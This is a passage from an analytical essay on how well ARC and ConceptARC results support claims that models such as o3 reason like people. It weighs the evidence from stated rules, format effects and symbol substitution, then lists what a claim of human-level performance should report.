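o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text puzzles can substantially overestimate how well models reason with human-like abstractions.

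### How strong the ConceptARC evidence is

The 7% is a minimum, because the researchers couldn't classify almost a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers. Some people wrote nothing useful and others were unclear. Excluding those answers raises the figure to 9%. If all of them relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people who understand a puzzle may still not bother to explain it, but the gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

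The earlier study also kept no rules for people's wrong answers. Across all 480 puzzles, counting both right and wrong answers, the published figures imply that o3 stated the intended rule about 57% of the time. For people, the figure is at least 54%, and it could be as high as 95% if everyone whose rule is missing or unclear had the right idea. It is probably well above 54%, because some people must have understood the rule and then made a mistake in the drawing. Still, the data don't prove that people find the intended rule more often than o3.

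The difference in format is a more serious problem. People who see colours can't sort them by code number, so they couldn't use some of the models' shortcuts. Beger and colleagues also found that people's rules more often contained words like "object" and "shape", while models' rules contained words like "cell" and "row". But anyone who received a table of digits might write about cells and rows. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on these text puzzles demonstrates human-like abstraction. Their evidence is enough to undermine that assumption, but it can't show how much of the difference between people and models is due to the format.

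The classifications are also human labels, made by judging each rule against what the designers intended. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 85% (a kappa of 0.70). That is reasonably reliable, and random disagreements couldn't produce a large gap between people and models, but a bias shared by the annotators could. Models' rules are often recognisable from their wording, so an annotator who expects models to take shortcuts may judge an awkward but valid rule more harshly.

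A model's stated rule may also not describe how it reached its answer, just as people's explanations of their own choices may not. The models' rules matched their grids in more than 90% of the cases checked, so the rules were usually accurate descriptions, but this doesn't show that the models had followed them. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles.

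A further experiment avoids most of these problems because it doesn't rely on stated rules. Beger and colleagues gave a newer model, GPT-5.2, the original ARC puzzles in text form, but replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers suggest that the model relied too heavily on the usual digits. Strings of punctuation may also simply be harder for a model to process. The researchers could test this by shuffling the digits instead of replacing them with symbols.

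With images, accuracy seems to underestimate the models. When it could use Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Switching from text to images lowered its accuracy by 46 points, but lowered how often it stated the intended rule by only about 17. Many of its mistakes came from misreading the image, such as getting the size of the grid wrong. o3 clearly understood many puzzles that it failed, though the two measures aren't equally strict, because one wrong cell makes a grid incorrect while a loosely worded rule can still count as correct.

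### Whether models need human-like reasons

Millière and Rathkopf would object to treating every unintended rule as a weakness. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. In their view, competence depends on how widely a method works. A model whose method of addition works for all numbers can add, even if no person uses that method, whereas a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't.

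They consider the objection that people are the natural standard because human thought is the only clear example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They accept people as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a definition of what counts. If researchers define an ability partly by how people carry it out, models lack it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

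Beger and colleagues argue that models need to share people's abstractions to generalise as people do and to explain themselves in ways people understand. But they don't call unintended rules wrong, and they accept that unusual reasoning can be valuable, for example in finding new patterns in protein data.

The point about generalising is an argument for rules that work widely, and many unintended rules do not. To find the bottom shape in a stack, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest part of its bounding box, which worked on the examples but would fail if the bottom shape were solid. However, o3 solved a puzzle about extracting a repeated pattern with a long procedure for finding the shortest repeating block of rows and columns. The researchers classified this rule as unintended too, but it might work on any grid made of repeated tiles. Testing both rules on new puzzles where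 they give different answers from the intended rules could show how widely each one works.

The point about explanation supports requiring human-like reasons, but only for some purposes. People who work with a model need to predict when it will fail, which is easier if it uses the same concepts they do. A benchmark that claims to measure human-like reasoning also has to check the reasoning. This applies to ARC, which François Chollet explicitly designed to measure a human-like form of intelligence. The reasons don't matter for a claim that a model solves more puzzles than people do.

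### What a claim about human level must state

Many papers don't compare models with people. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, 146 papers gave a human baseline and 305 didn't. When papers do give a baseline, it often can't support the claims based on it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the best systems outscored people on six. On most of the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they had answered 100, or 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%, but a score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points.

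The human scores in SuperGLUE measured different things. On most tasks they measured the majority answer of several people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer, but on one task they averaged individual scores. Cowley and colleagues mention a claim of better-than-human image classification that relied on a single annotator.

A claim that a model is above or below human level should therefore state:

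- **Who took the test.** This includes how many people there were, their expertise, how much they varied, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best result.
- **Which items each side answered.** If people answered only a sample, the claim needs a margin of error.
- **What each side saw and how it could answer.** Text and images can reverse the result, as they did for o3.
- **How each side prepared.** Instructions, examples, practice and feedback all count.
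- **What each side could use.** For people, this means time, pay, tools and number of attempts, and for models, tools, attempts and the amount of reasoning.
- **How the answers were scored.** Readers need to know what the key represents and whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts.
- **Whether the claim is about scores or ability.** A claim about ability needs further evidence, such as results on altered items or an analysis of the reasoning.

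Reporting standards already cover some of these details. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to describe the resources people had and to justify any human score that is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a sound human comparison as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting many claims about models, because readers also need to know how the researchers set up the model.

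On ConceptARC, o3 produced 77.1% of the grids correctly with one attempt at each puzzle in text form and a medium amount of reasoning. Online participants, who saw images, got 73% right on their first attempt. When o3 also received images and could run Python, it scored 29.2%. The same model could therefore be described as above or below human level on the same puzzles, compared with the same people, depending on which of its scores is used.
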